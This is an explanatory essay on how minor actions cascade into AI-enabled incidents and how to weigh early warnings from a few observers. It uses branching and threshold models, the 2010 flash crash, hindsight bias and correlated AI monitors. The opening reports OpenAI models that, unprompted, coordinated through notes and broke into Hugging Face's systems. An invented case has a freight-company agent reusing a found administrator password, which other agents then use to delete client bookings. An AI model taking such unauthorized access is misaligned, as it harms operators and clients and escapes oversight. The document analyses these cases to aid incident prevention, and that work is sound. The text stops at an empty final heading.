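# How small early actions grow into large AI-enabled incidents, and whether warnings from a few observers can be acted on

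## The events, the roles and the two questions

An AI-enabled incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system helps to cause harm or gives someone or something unauthorized access to a computer system. Some large incidents began with something minor. On 12 May 2026, an AI model at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was stuck on a training exercise that required a file it could not reach. It left a note on a shared server asking others to upload the file. According to OpenAI's technical report, other models found such notes and began leaving their own. Two months later, OpenAI's models were running commands inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages in late May.

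A chain like this raises two questions: why a note grew into a break-in, and whether the team saw enough in May to act.

### Events and roles

The seed event is the first minor action or fault from which investigators can trace a larger incident. How far back they trace is partly their choice. OpenAI's story could as well begin four days before the note, with a different agent and a different impossible task. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists when an incident begins and ends as an unsettled question. It also finds that the definitions in use disagree about near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The EU's AI Act counts only harm that occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near misses. A warning shot is a limited incident that people take as evidence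 that a much worse one is possible. OpenAI uses the phrase for its own case in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

A cascade is growth in which each step makes further steps possible or more likely. If a password found on one machine opens a second machine, which holds the password to a third, that is a cascade even if it stops at five machines. A faulty update that breaks ten thousand machines at once is not a cascade, despite its size, because it all happens in a single step.

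*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines AI agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. In practice, an agent is usually a language model with tools, such as a browser, a place to run code, or access to someone's accounts. A plain chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent can take actions itself, such as sending an email.

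Any such event involves several parties. The instigator is the person or agent whose action starts the chain or draws others into it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the AI system and could stop it. An intermediary is any person, online service, program or other agent through which the effect reaches the victim. An observer is anyone, or any monitoring tool, that sees a sign of trouble before the main harm. People still do much of this observing. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Escalation means passing a report to someone with the power to act, so telling a colleague who is equally powerless does not count.

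The AI system's role varies from event to event. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) sorts 487 published records of agent-related events by who did what. The agent acted in 380, the AI system was the target in 69, and a person acted on the system's output in 36.

### Accident and misuse

Writers on AI risk commonly sort it by intention. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, and accidents as harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Two invented cases show the roles in misuse and in accidents.

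In the accident, a dispatcher at a freight company asks the company's AI agent to merge duplicate customer records before Monday. The agent hits a permissions error, finds an administrator's password in an old settings file and uses it. It also saves the password to a file in a shared folder so that later runs will not hit the same error. Over the weekend, other agents at the company read the file and use the password for their own jobs. One of them, instructed to free up storage, deletes the bookings of eleven clients. A night-shift technician had opened the folder on Saturday and thought the file looked odd.

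The dispatcher started this and wanted only a tidy list. The first agent is an intermediary between the dispatcher and the clients, and also an instigator, because its note drew in the others. The company is the operator and one of the victims. The technician is an observer, but also acts for the operator if the night shift has authority to switch agents off. In that case, the technician has nobody to escalate to and has to decide whether to switch them off.

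In the misuse case, a swindler has an AI model write emails in the name of a housing association, telling tenants to pay their rent into a new account. One tenant pays, and forwards the email to the building's group chat so that the neighbours won't be late. Nine of them pay too. The swindler intended all of this. The tenant is a victim, an intermediary and, for those nine neighbours, the instigator, despite intending none of it. Who the operator is depends on the set-up. If the swindler used a company's chatbot, the company is the operator, and it might notice the requests and can close the swindler's chatbot account. If the swindler downloaded a model and runs it at home, the swindler is both instigator and operator, and a suspicious neighbour has to go to the bank or the police, neither of which can switch the model off.

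Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the two categories leave out too much, because both direct attention to the last step before the harm. Their example is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that jumpy braking would make the car look bad when they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Calling this an accident is correct but explains very little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The same applies to the freight company. The password could have been found during any of a dozen jobs, and it would still be there if the company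 sacked the dispatcher.

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to the word "accident", arguing that it absolves developers who should have known better and that a side effect they knew about is not an accident. Steven Byrnes replied that people are often blamed for accidents. The official commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for example, assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes also wanted a word to distinguish catastrophes that the people who switched the system on wanted from those they did not. That seems a good enough reason to keep "accident" in a narrow sense, meaning an incident whose harm nobody intended, whether or not somebody was careless. Krueger may still be right to worry about how listeners hear the word.

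Both kinds of incident have been recorded many times. Kumar and colleagues' registry holds 110 records of attacks or attempted attacks outside the laboratory and 92 records of failures with no adversary. These counts cover only published cases, so they cannot establish which kind is more common.

### Growth and the time for checking

Whether a small event grows depends at least as much on its surroundings as on the event itself. Agents presumably hit permissions errors every day without consequence. The error at the freight company mattered because the agents shared a folder, one password opened everything, and it was the weekend. If any of these had been different, the only results might have been a failed job and an annoyed dispatcher.

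When to act on a sign that few people have seen depends on the evidence and the consequences. Whether the technician should wake somebody at three in the morning over an odd file depends on how reliable the technician's impression is, how often odd files turn out to matter (the base rate), and what would be lost by stopping the agents until Monday. A false alarm is a warning when there is no danger. A miss is a danger that either came without warning or came with a warning nobody acted on.

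Someone can answer either question without being able to answer the other. A security engineer may understand how a leaked password spreads but not know whether a particular file contains one. Or a fault may show unmistakable signs but be harmless because nothing else connects to it.

Time links the two questions. Suppose that the number of compromised accounts doubles every *d* hours and stands at *n* when somebody notices. The operator then has *d* × log₂(*N*/*n*) hours before it reaches *N*. If the number doubles every three hours, four accounts are already lost and the operator can bear to lose at most sixty-four, that leaves twelve hours. The observer's hesitation, the search for whoever is on call, the check itself and the shutdown must all fit within that time. Noticing at two accounts instead of four adds only three hours, while slowing the spread to one doubling every six hours adds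 twelve. Real cascades do not grow so evenly, but they can be about this fast. In the July intrusion, according to OpenAI, the agents went from running code in one isolated part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

The faster a cascade can grow, the weaker the evidence an operator has to act on, and the more false alarms the operator must accept to miss fewer incidents. How much harm a false alarm does depends a lot on the action taken. Pausing an agent for an hour does less harm and is easier to undo than reporting a customer to the police.

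### Cases with known endings

Anyone who studies incidents starts from a bad ending and works backwards, and this distorts the picture in two ways.

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. In the classic experiment, published in 1975 and reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), students read a short passage about an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Some students were given no ending. Others were told that one of the four had happened, whether or not it had. All of them then estimated from the passage how likely each outcome had been. In one version, students without an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57%. Across six versions, telling students that an outcome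 had happened raised their estimate of its likelihood in all 24 cases, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The ending students believed also affected which facts they thought had mattered, which is the more troubling result for anyone judging old warnings. On a seven-point scale of relevance, the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.8 among those who believed in a British victory and 4.1 among those who believed in a Gurkha one. An odd file in a shared folder would presumably also seem more relevant after the bookings had vanished. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who had been told an ending to answer as if they did not know it, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

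Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations in the as-if-you-did-not-know version. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran that version with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and an effect of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. (The two failures may overlap, since both added measures of depression and reported their results in nearly the same words.) The effect in short written stories may well be smaller than reported in 1975. But the wider case for the bias rests on other evidence. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, covers findings from many experimental and real-world settings,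 and notes that other disciplines have implicated the bias in problems of medical diagnosis, court judgments and safety engineering.

Fischhoff also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. For the freight company, that would mean asking what else was on the technician's screen that Saturday and how many odd files earlier in the year had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That is probably true, but hindsight bias would lead anyone to write the same thing.

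Selection bias arises earlier, when cases enter the record for reasons related to the question being studied. Suppose agents leave a thousand stray notes in a year and one of them leads to a break-in. Someone who studies break-ins will find that this one began with a note. Nobody studies the other 999 notes because they led to no incident, so nobody learns that such notes are nearly always harmless.

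Public databases include only harms that somebody noticed, connected with AI and described in a published account that the database's editors then found. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, lists reliance on media coverage as its first limitation, because unreported incidents are missing and large English-speaking companies are overrepresented. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that a rising count can mean more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use, and that the raw number doesn't separate them. A few prolific sources can also affect the results. Of the 336 records in which Kumar and colleagues found a generative AI agent acting, 24% involved real harm, but the share rises to 40% when the ten websites that supplied the most records are left out.

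*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging near misses, which are failures caught before they took effect, to measure how often systems fail separately from how often failures do harm. Aviation has long had a confidential system for reporting near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### What each kind of evidence can show

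Mathematical models, laboratory experiments, reconstructed cases and incident counts each avoid some of these difficulties. A model works out what follows from stated assumptions. For example, an outbreak tends to keep growing if the reproduction number, R (the average number of further events that each event directly causes), is above one, but somebody has to find the real value of R. An experimenter can start the same small event a hundred times, change one condition and include the runs that die out, but the setting is artificial. A reconstructed case shows the order of steps and who knew what when, provided that the logs survive and the operator shares them. Ezell and colleagues point out that public reports usually leave out an agent's written reasoning and browser history, which are often what an investigator most needs. Even a perfect reconstruction covers only one run of events, and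 its outcome is already known. Collected reports can show which routes to harm exist. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the AI Incident Database to identify six mechanisms by which AI systems do harm. Counts also give a minimum for the true amount of harm. Turning a count into a rate requires knowing how much AI was used, and for most kinds of harm nobody outside the companies knows that.

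## Mathematical models of how a small event grows

The simplest model of a cascade is the branching process, in which one seed event causes some number of further events, each of these causes some more, and so on. The average size of the cascade depends only on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of further events each event directly causes. The seed causes R events on average, and those cause R² in total. If R is below one, the average total, including the seed, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). This is 2 events when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

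Few cascades are close to the average size. The table below assumes that the number of events each event causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events.

| R | Average total | Median total | Cascades that stop at the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 | 37% |

As R rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average cascade grows tenfold while the median stays at two events, because the increase comes from a few enormous cascades. An operator who looked only at everyday incidents would see almost no sign that R had risen. Small reductions in R also have a large effect in this range. Reducing R by a tenth, from 0.99 to 0.891, cuts the average from 100 events to about 9.

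When R is above one, the formula no longer applies, because the average total has no upper limit in an endless population. Many seeds still die out. A cascade dies out only if all its branches do, so if the number of events that each event triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the probability *q* of dying out satisfies *q* = e^(−R(1−*q*)). That gives about 42% at R = 1.5 and 20% at R = 2. If a few events cause most of the spread, the chance of dying out is much higher for the same R. Suppose nine in ten leaked passwords open nothing and one in ten opens twenty accounts, each holding another password. R is again 2, but about 92% of leaks die out.

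When a cascade takes off, its final size depends on the size of the population it can reach. In a closed population where anyone can affect anyone and nobody is affected twice, a large outbreak at R = 1.5 reaches about 58% of the members. From the same single seed, that is roughly 117 agents out of 200, or 11,700 out of 20,000. The size of the seed is therefore a poor guide to the size of the outcome. Having more seeds does make a take-off more likely, because every seed has to die out to prevent one. With five independent seeds at R = 1.5, the chance that all of them die out is only about 1%.

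*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents working in separate sessions. In the simplest version of its model, R is the number of other sessions a misbehaving session passes work to before it recovers or somebody stops it, multiplied by the probability that a recipient continues the misbehaviour. If a session passes work to four others and each has a 20% chance of continuing the misbehaviour, R is 0.8 and the average cascade involves five sessions. Stopping misbehaving sessions twice as fast halves R.

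The model also separates how often cascades start from how large they grow. If an agent makes a spontaneous error on average once in a million decisions, a company whose agents make a million decisions a week has a 63% chance of at least one such error that week. Training that halves the rate of spontaneous errors halves the number of cascades but not their average size. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the total number of bad events by the same amount, because it halves the average size of a cascade.

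The arithmetic assumes that seeds arise independently, but Wu and colleagues point out that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster. They also say that R has to be measured inside a running system rather than inferred from a test of a single handoff, since limited capacity, repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can all move the threshold.

### Thresholds

A branching process assumes that every exposure has its own separate chance of succeeding. This assumption suits a leaked password, which either opens an account or doesn't, but it describes less well how people, and perhaps agents, behave when they look at how many others have done something before doing it themselves.

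Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person a threshold, the number or share of the group that the person has to see act before joining in. His main example is a riot, which gets safer to join as it grows because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, one person breaks a window and nobody joins, because everyone else has to see at least two people act first.

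The average thresholds of the two crowds differ by a hundredth of a person. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would nevertheless describe one crowd as radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and a share *r* has joined, then *F*(*r*) will have joined at the next step. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter did not try to explain where the thresholds come from.

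This extreme fragility depends on people following their thresholds exactly. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the strict rule with a probability that rises smoothly as the crowd approaches a person's threshold, and also let people drop out again. At one of the noise levels they used, someone with threshold 2 who sees a single rioter joins with a probability of about 45% at each step. A gap of one person then hardly matters, and most of the unpredictability disappeared from their simulations. Noise can also start a cascade without an "instigator", Granovetter's term for someone with threshold zero. A crowd with no instigators never riots if everyone follows their threshold exactly, but with noise somebody eventually acts before their threshold is reached, and this can be enough to set off the others. Language models usually generate text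 partly at random, so the noisy version is probably the better guide to AI agents. If so, an operator can't assume that a group of agents is safe from cascades because none of them is inclined to go first.

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) places the thresholds on a network where each node switches on when a fixed fraction of its neighbours have. Watts calls a node vulnerable if one active neighbour is enough to switch it on. At a fraction of 18%, these are the nodes with five neighbours or fewer. A single seed can set off a very large cascade only if the vulnerable nodes form a large enough connected cluster, which amounts to R being above one when only vulnerable nodes are counted. On a random network with the 18% rule, this R is about 1.9 when nodes have three neighbours on average and about 0.1 when they have ten. The extra connections make a large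 cascade harder to start because each neighbour is a smaller fraction of the total.

They also make the rare failure worse. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 neighbours, just inside the limit where large cascades remain possible. Almost every cascade was tiny, but one spread through the whole network. The seed that caused it could not be distinguished beforehand from the others. Anyone who had watched only the harmless trials would have called the network safe. Watts could not tell which real systems behave like this because there was too little data on cascade sizes.

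When a network is too stable for one node to set off a cascade, the number of nodes activated at the start, called seeds, matters more. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) includes simulations of networks with 4,500 nodes and an average of 11.5 neighbours per node. About 215 randomly chosen seeds, just under 5% of the network, set off a full cascade perhaps a fifth of the time. The shift from too few seeds to enough typically happened within about 10% of that number. Such a network can absorb scattered faults for years and still fail when one faulty update hits two hundred machines at once.

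### When an error spreads between agents

AI agents that work together read each other's output, so a false statement in one agent's message can become a premise in another's work. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this on a network whose links record which agents read which. The model tracks *s*, the probability that a given agent has adopted the error. In each round, an agent that has adopted the error passes it to each of its readers with probability β, the transmission rate, and drops it with probability δ, the correction rate, which covers forgetting, reconsidering and outside checks.

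The full equation is awkward, because an agent can't adopt an error it already holds and two colleagues may pass on the same error in the same round. While the error is still rare, both complications are negligible. Each agent's probability in the next round is then what it kept, (1 − δ)*s*, plus β times the sum of the probabilities of the agents it reads. For all agents at once:

**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] **s**(*t*)

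Here **s** is the list of probabilities, *I* leaves the list unchanged, and *A* is a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Applying *A* again and again multiplies the list, in the long run, by a fixed factor per round. This factor is the spectral radius of the network, ρ(*A*). The error therefore grows at first if (1 − δ) + βρ(*A*) is greater than one, or more simply if

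βρ(*A*) > δ

If a hub agent exchanges messages in both directions with four partners, an error at the hub reaches all four in one round, and all four can send it back in the next. The error is multiplied by four over two rounds, or by √4 = 2 per round, so the spectral radius ρ(*A*) is 2. With only two partners, the radius is √2, about 1.41. If the agents' transmission (β) is 0.1 and correction (δ) is 0.15 in both cases, the error grows by about 5% a round with four partners, because 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 is more than 0.15. With two partners it slowly fades, because 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.141 is less than 0.15. Dividing βρ(*A*) by δ gives a rough equivalent of R, which is 1.33 with four partners and 0.94 with two.

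Early growth also depends on where the error starts, which the condition doesn't include. In the network with four partners, an error that starts at the hub contributes twice as much to early growth as one that starts with a partner.

The condition's main weakness appears in one-way pipelines. If five agents work in a line, each reading only the one before, no message comes back. The error can't multiply through repeated passing, so the spectral radius is zero. Since β × 0 never exceeds a positive correction rate, the condition predicts no growth at any transmission rate. Yet such a line reached 92% coverage in a test that Xie and colleagues ran with a harmless codeword in place of an error. The two results are compatible because the spectral radius describes whether something keeps growing round after round, and an error in a line of five can spread no further than the last agent. But a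 user who receives that agent's report cares whether the error reached it, so the useful quantity for a pipeline is the chance that the error survives every handoff. At a transmission rate of 0.92, that chance is 0.92⁴, or about 72%, for a single pass through four handoffs. Adding one message channel from any agent back to the one before it raises the spectral radius from zero to one.

Xie and colleagues describe their condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. It treats transmission and correction as constant across tasks and stages of work. When correction is close to zero, as it was in most of their fitted examples, the ratio βρ(*A*)/δ becomes unstable and only the inequality is usable. Applying the condition to a real system therefore first requires laboratory measurements of how readily agents pass on errors.

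### Normal accidents and their critics

Watts includes complex organisations among the systems in which one failure makes the next more likely, and cites *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow wrote it after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and used no equations. The book sorts technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few ways to pause or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so there is usually time to fix problems. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and engineers understand how it fails. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled.

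Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small faults will eventually combine in a way that nobody can understand in time to stop. Such accidents are "normal" because they result from the system's design, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not prevent them, since each device adds parts that can interact. There is also no obvious way to organise the staff, because tight coupling calls for central control and drilled responses, while complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to use their judgement.

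Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied with counterexamples. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. They credited overlapping checks, constant training, rewards for people who report their own mistakes, and authority that shifts to whoever knows most when work speeds up. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing. Organisations like these seem to combine the discipline and improvisation that Perrow thought incompatible.

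However, the Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, and Watts's simulations show that a good record can be weak evidence of safety. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined the US nuclear weapons system, which had never had an accidental detonation, and found a series of alarming near misses. His conclusions were closer to Perrow's. Perrow's critics object that "complex" and "tightly coupled" have no agreed measure and that, after an accident, almost any system seems to have been both. This objection is serious because hindsight distorts people's judgement of which facts mattered.

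The two sides may disagree less than it appears, since both could be right about different organisations. In the terms of the network model, the Berkeley researchers describe ways to raise the correction rate, and Perrow describes systems whose links are too many and too fast for correction to keep up. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, divide their advice on AI agents the same way. They want engineers to map how a system's layers, from hardware up to the agents, depend on one another, which would make the system less opaque. They also recommend loosening the coupling with checkpoints between layers, so that an agent doesn't act on a model's output until the output has passed a test. Perrow's warning about extra parts applies to their third proposal, redundancy within and across layers.

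### The flash crash of 2010

The stock-market collapse of 6 May 2010 shows most of these mechanisms, though the programs involved followed simple trading rules and were not AI in today's sense. According to the CFTC and SEC's official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), American share indices had already fallen more than 4% that day when they dropped another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

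The May 6 flash crash began with a large but legitimate order. A fund manager wanted to protect its investments against a further fall by selling 75,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts on an index of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the manager used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, bought the early contracts and then traded many of them back and forth. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., these traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts but sold only about 2,000 to reduce their holdings.

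The program counted all this passing around as volume, so it sold faster, which gave the traders more contracts to pass around. R for this loop is roughly 0.09 times the number of times each contract changes hands before someone keeps it. If contracts change hands five times, R is 0.45 and the loop slightly less than doubles the trading. If they change hands more than eleven times, R exceeds one. Real markets are more complicated, but the calculation shows how selling at 9% of volume, which looks cautious, can become dangerous when volume no longer reflects real demand.

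This did not require anyone to panic. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared transaction records from that day with those from the previous three days and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original program kept selling until 2:51, while prices were rising. The cascade therefore ended while the program that started it was still selling, which is hard to explain if the order alone was to blame. The pause may have worked by weakening the coupling and giving buyers time to return, although we can't tell from one event whether prices would have recovered anyway. Meanwhile, a second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45,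 this time in individual shares.

The order from the fund manager, Waddell & Reed, was very large for the thirteen minutes in which it mattered, though ordinary for the full day. The firm denied that the order had been disruptive. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it pointed out that 75,000 contracts were about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day, a size the market normally absorbs easily. But a day's total is a poor comparison for something that happened in minutes. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By FOW's account of the official figures, all the sellers who were reducing their investments, rather than trading in and out, sold a net 80,000 in that time, and the corresponding buyers took only 50,000. The program therefore made up about 44% of that selling, and its 35,000 contracts exceeded the 30,000 that those buyers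 did not take.

The finding that there had been no manipulation did not reassure Drum (2010), a journalist at *Mother Jones*. Drum argued that regulators can at least watch for manipulation, but that a market isn't very stable if one big order can crash it on a day when traders are nervous.

### Adaptation and intent

Five years later, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that day which he meant to cancel, to make it appear that others wanted to sell. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed. In the models above, his orders would count as ordinary selling pressure, because none of the models includes a person who wants a cascade.

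An accidental fault can start anywhere, but an attacker can look for the hub, reword a message until agents believe it, and keep trying. Watts found that a highly connected starting point is much more likely than an average one to set off a large cascade in a sparse network, though not in a dense one. If one seed in a thousand takes over the system, as in Watts's nearly stable network, an accident of that size may be years away, but an attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Estimates of R from accidental failures will usually be too low for a deliberate attack on the same system.

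A fixed R does not account for people and agents changing what they do during a cascade. These changes often help, as when engineers who see that something is wrong start checking messages they would have accepted unchecked an hour before, which raises the correction rate. They can also make the cascade worse. If an operator closes a shared folder, agents that still have an impossible task may find another place to leave notes, adding a link that was not in the network when somebody calculated its radius. Xie and colleagues do not model adversaries that react to events. An operator who uses such a model would have to recalculate after each countermeasure, based on what the agents are doing by then.

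## How much a report from one or a few observers should count

Suppose the night-shift technician at the freight company does report the odd file. Some invented numbers help show how much the report should count. One odd file in 1,000 is dangerous, and a technician who looks at these files finds 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones suspicious.

If 100 of 100,000 unusual files are dangerous, technicians might report 80 of those, along with 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 5,075 reports, or about 1.6%, would then concern a real danger.

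Bayes' rule gives the answer for any other numbers. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of dangers that an observer reports and *f* the share of harmless cases that set off a false alarm, the probability that a reported case is dangerous is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Several reports are easier to combine using odds. Each independent report multiplies the odds of danger by *h*/*f*, which here is 0.8/0.05 = 16. The odds start at 1 to 999. One report raises them to 16 to 999, a probability of 1.6%. A second raises them to 256 to 999, or 20%, and a third to 4,096 to 999, or 80%. Three independent reports can therefore justify a firm belief in a rare danger, even though a single report would be wrong about 98% of the time.

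Ignoring the base rate when judging such a report is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out its consequences for software that detects break-ins. Its example is a small site whose computers log a million records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Even if the software caught every intrusion, a third of its alarms would be false at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about them at that point.

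When danger is rare, reducing false alarms makes a report more informative than catching more dangers does. If technicians spotted every dangerous file instead of 80%, a file reported once would have a 2.0% chance of being dangerous. If they still spotted 80% but cut their false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, the chance would be 7.4%.

Findings from people who looked and saw nothing wrong also count. Each one multiplies the odds of danger by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. If ten technicians opened the file and only three found it suspicious, the chance of danger is about 1 in 13,000, which is lower than before anyone looked. Three reports imply an 80% chance of danger only if nobody else checked, so the company also needs to know how many people opened the file.

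### Reports that share a source

Multiplying the odds by 16 for each report assumes that the observers are independent, meaning that one observer's report doesn't make another's more likely among dangerous files or among harmless ones. Suppose a colleague hears the technician's worry and passes it on without opening the file. The colleague would have done so whether or not the file was dangerous, so the second report multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 1.6%. If the colleague copies half the time and checks properly the other half, and the company can't tell which happened, the two reports together give a probability of 2.7%. If the company knew the colleague had checked properly, they would give 20%.

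Observers can also make the same mistakes without ever speaking to each other. This matters for operators who use several AI models as monitors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

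*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Adding more of the same kind could never bring the number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of their accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The problem is older than AI. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived bounds for any sources with correlated errors and found them remarkably low.

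Using better models doesn't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. Ten judges built from five small models counted as about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) counted as only 1.4, because although they made fewer mistakes, their mistakes overlapped more. It isn't clear that using models from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. Mixing strong and weak models did help on this measure, as adding five small models to six leading ones raised the count from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the three leading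 models from different companies still reached better majority verdicts alone.

These "effective" numbers measure how precisely a panel estimates an average, so they can't be used directly in Bayes' rule, but the correlation between observers' errors can. If two observers' errors had a correlation of 0.39, among both dangerous and harmless files, two reports would imply a 3.2% chance of danger, instead of the 20% implied if their errors were independent. Nobody in these studies was looking for incidents, so the correlation in monitoring could be quite different. The errors of a person who reads the file and a program that tracks logins are probably less correlated than those of two language models reading the same text.

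### Observers who follow each other

A different problem arises when observers can see each other's decisions. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who choose in turn. Each person has a private clue that is right with probability *p*, and sees earlier people's choices but not their clues.

In an information cascade, people reasonably ignore their own information, so others learn nothing from their decisions. For example, engineers might review an alert one after another, each with a private clue and knowledge of the earlier decisions, when danger and safety are equally likely at the outset. The first engineer follows their clue. The second does the same if their clue agrees with the first decision, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both dismiss the alert, the third should dismiss it too,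 even with a clue that points to danger, because the two dismissals outweigh it. The fourth knows that the third would have dismissed the alert regardless, and so learns nothing from that decision. This leaves the fourth engineer, and everyone after, in the same position as the third.

The chance that a long line of engineers settles on the wrong answer is

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

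If each engineer's clue is right 80% of the time, a single engineer working alone would be wrong 20% of the time. A hundred engineers judging in turn, each seeing the earlier judgments, would do only slightly better, settling on the wrong answer 14% of the time. If the hundred judged separately and then voted, they would almost never be wrong.

When danger is rare, an information cascade can begin with the first person. A technician who finds a file suspicious and knows the base rate puts the chance of danger at 1.6%. If the only choices are to sound the alarm or forget the file, forgetting it may well be reasonable. The next technician sees that nobody has sounded the alarm, learns nothing from this, and does the same. Three technicians might each find the file suspicious, and together their impressions would justify putting the chance of danger at 80%, but nobody combines them.

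Bikhchandani and colleagues also considered people who can see earlier clues as well as earlier decisions. Evidence then keeps building up, and enough contrary clues will overturn an early mistake. Information cascades break easily even when people see only earlier decisions. A public clue slightly weaker than one person's private clue can be enough to break one, because the whole crowd's behaviour rests on the first few decisions. An operator can use both findings by having observers write down what they saw before they read anyone else's conclusion, and by making it very easy to record a mild suspicion.

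### Acting on a small probability

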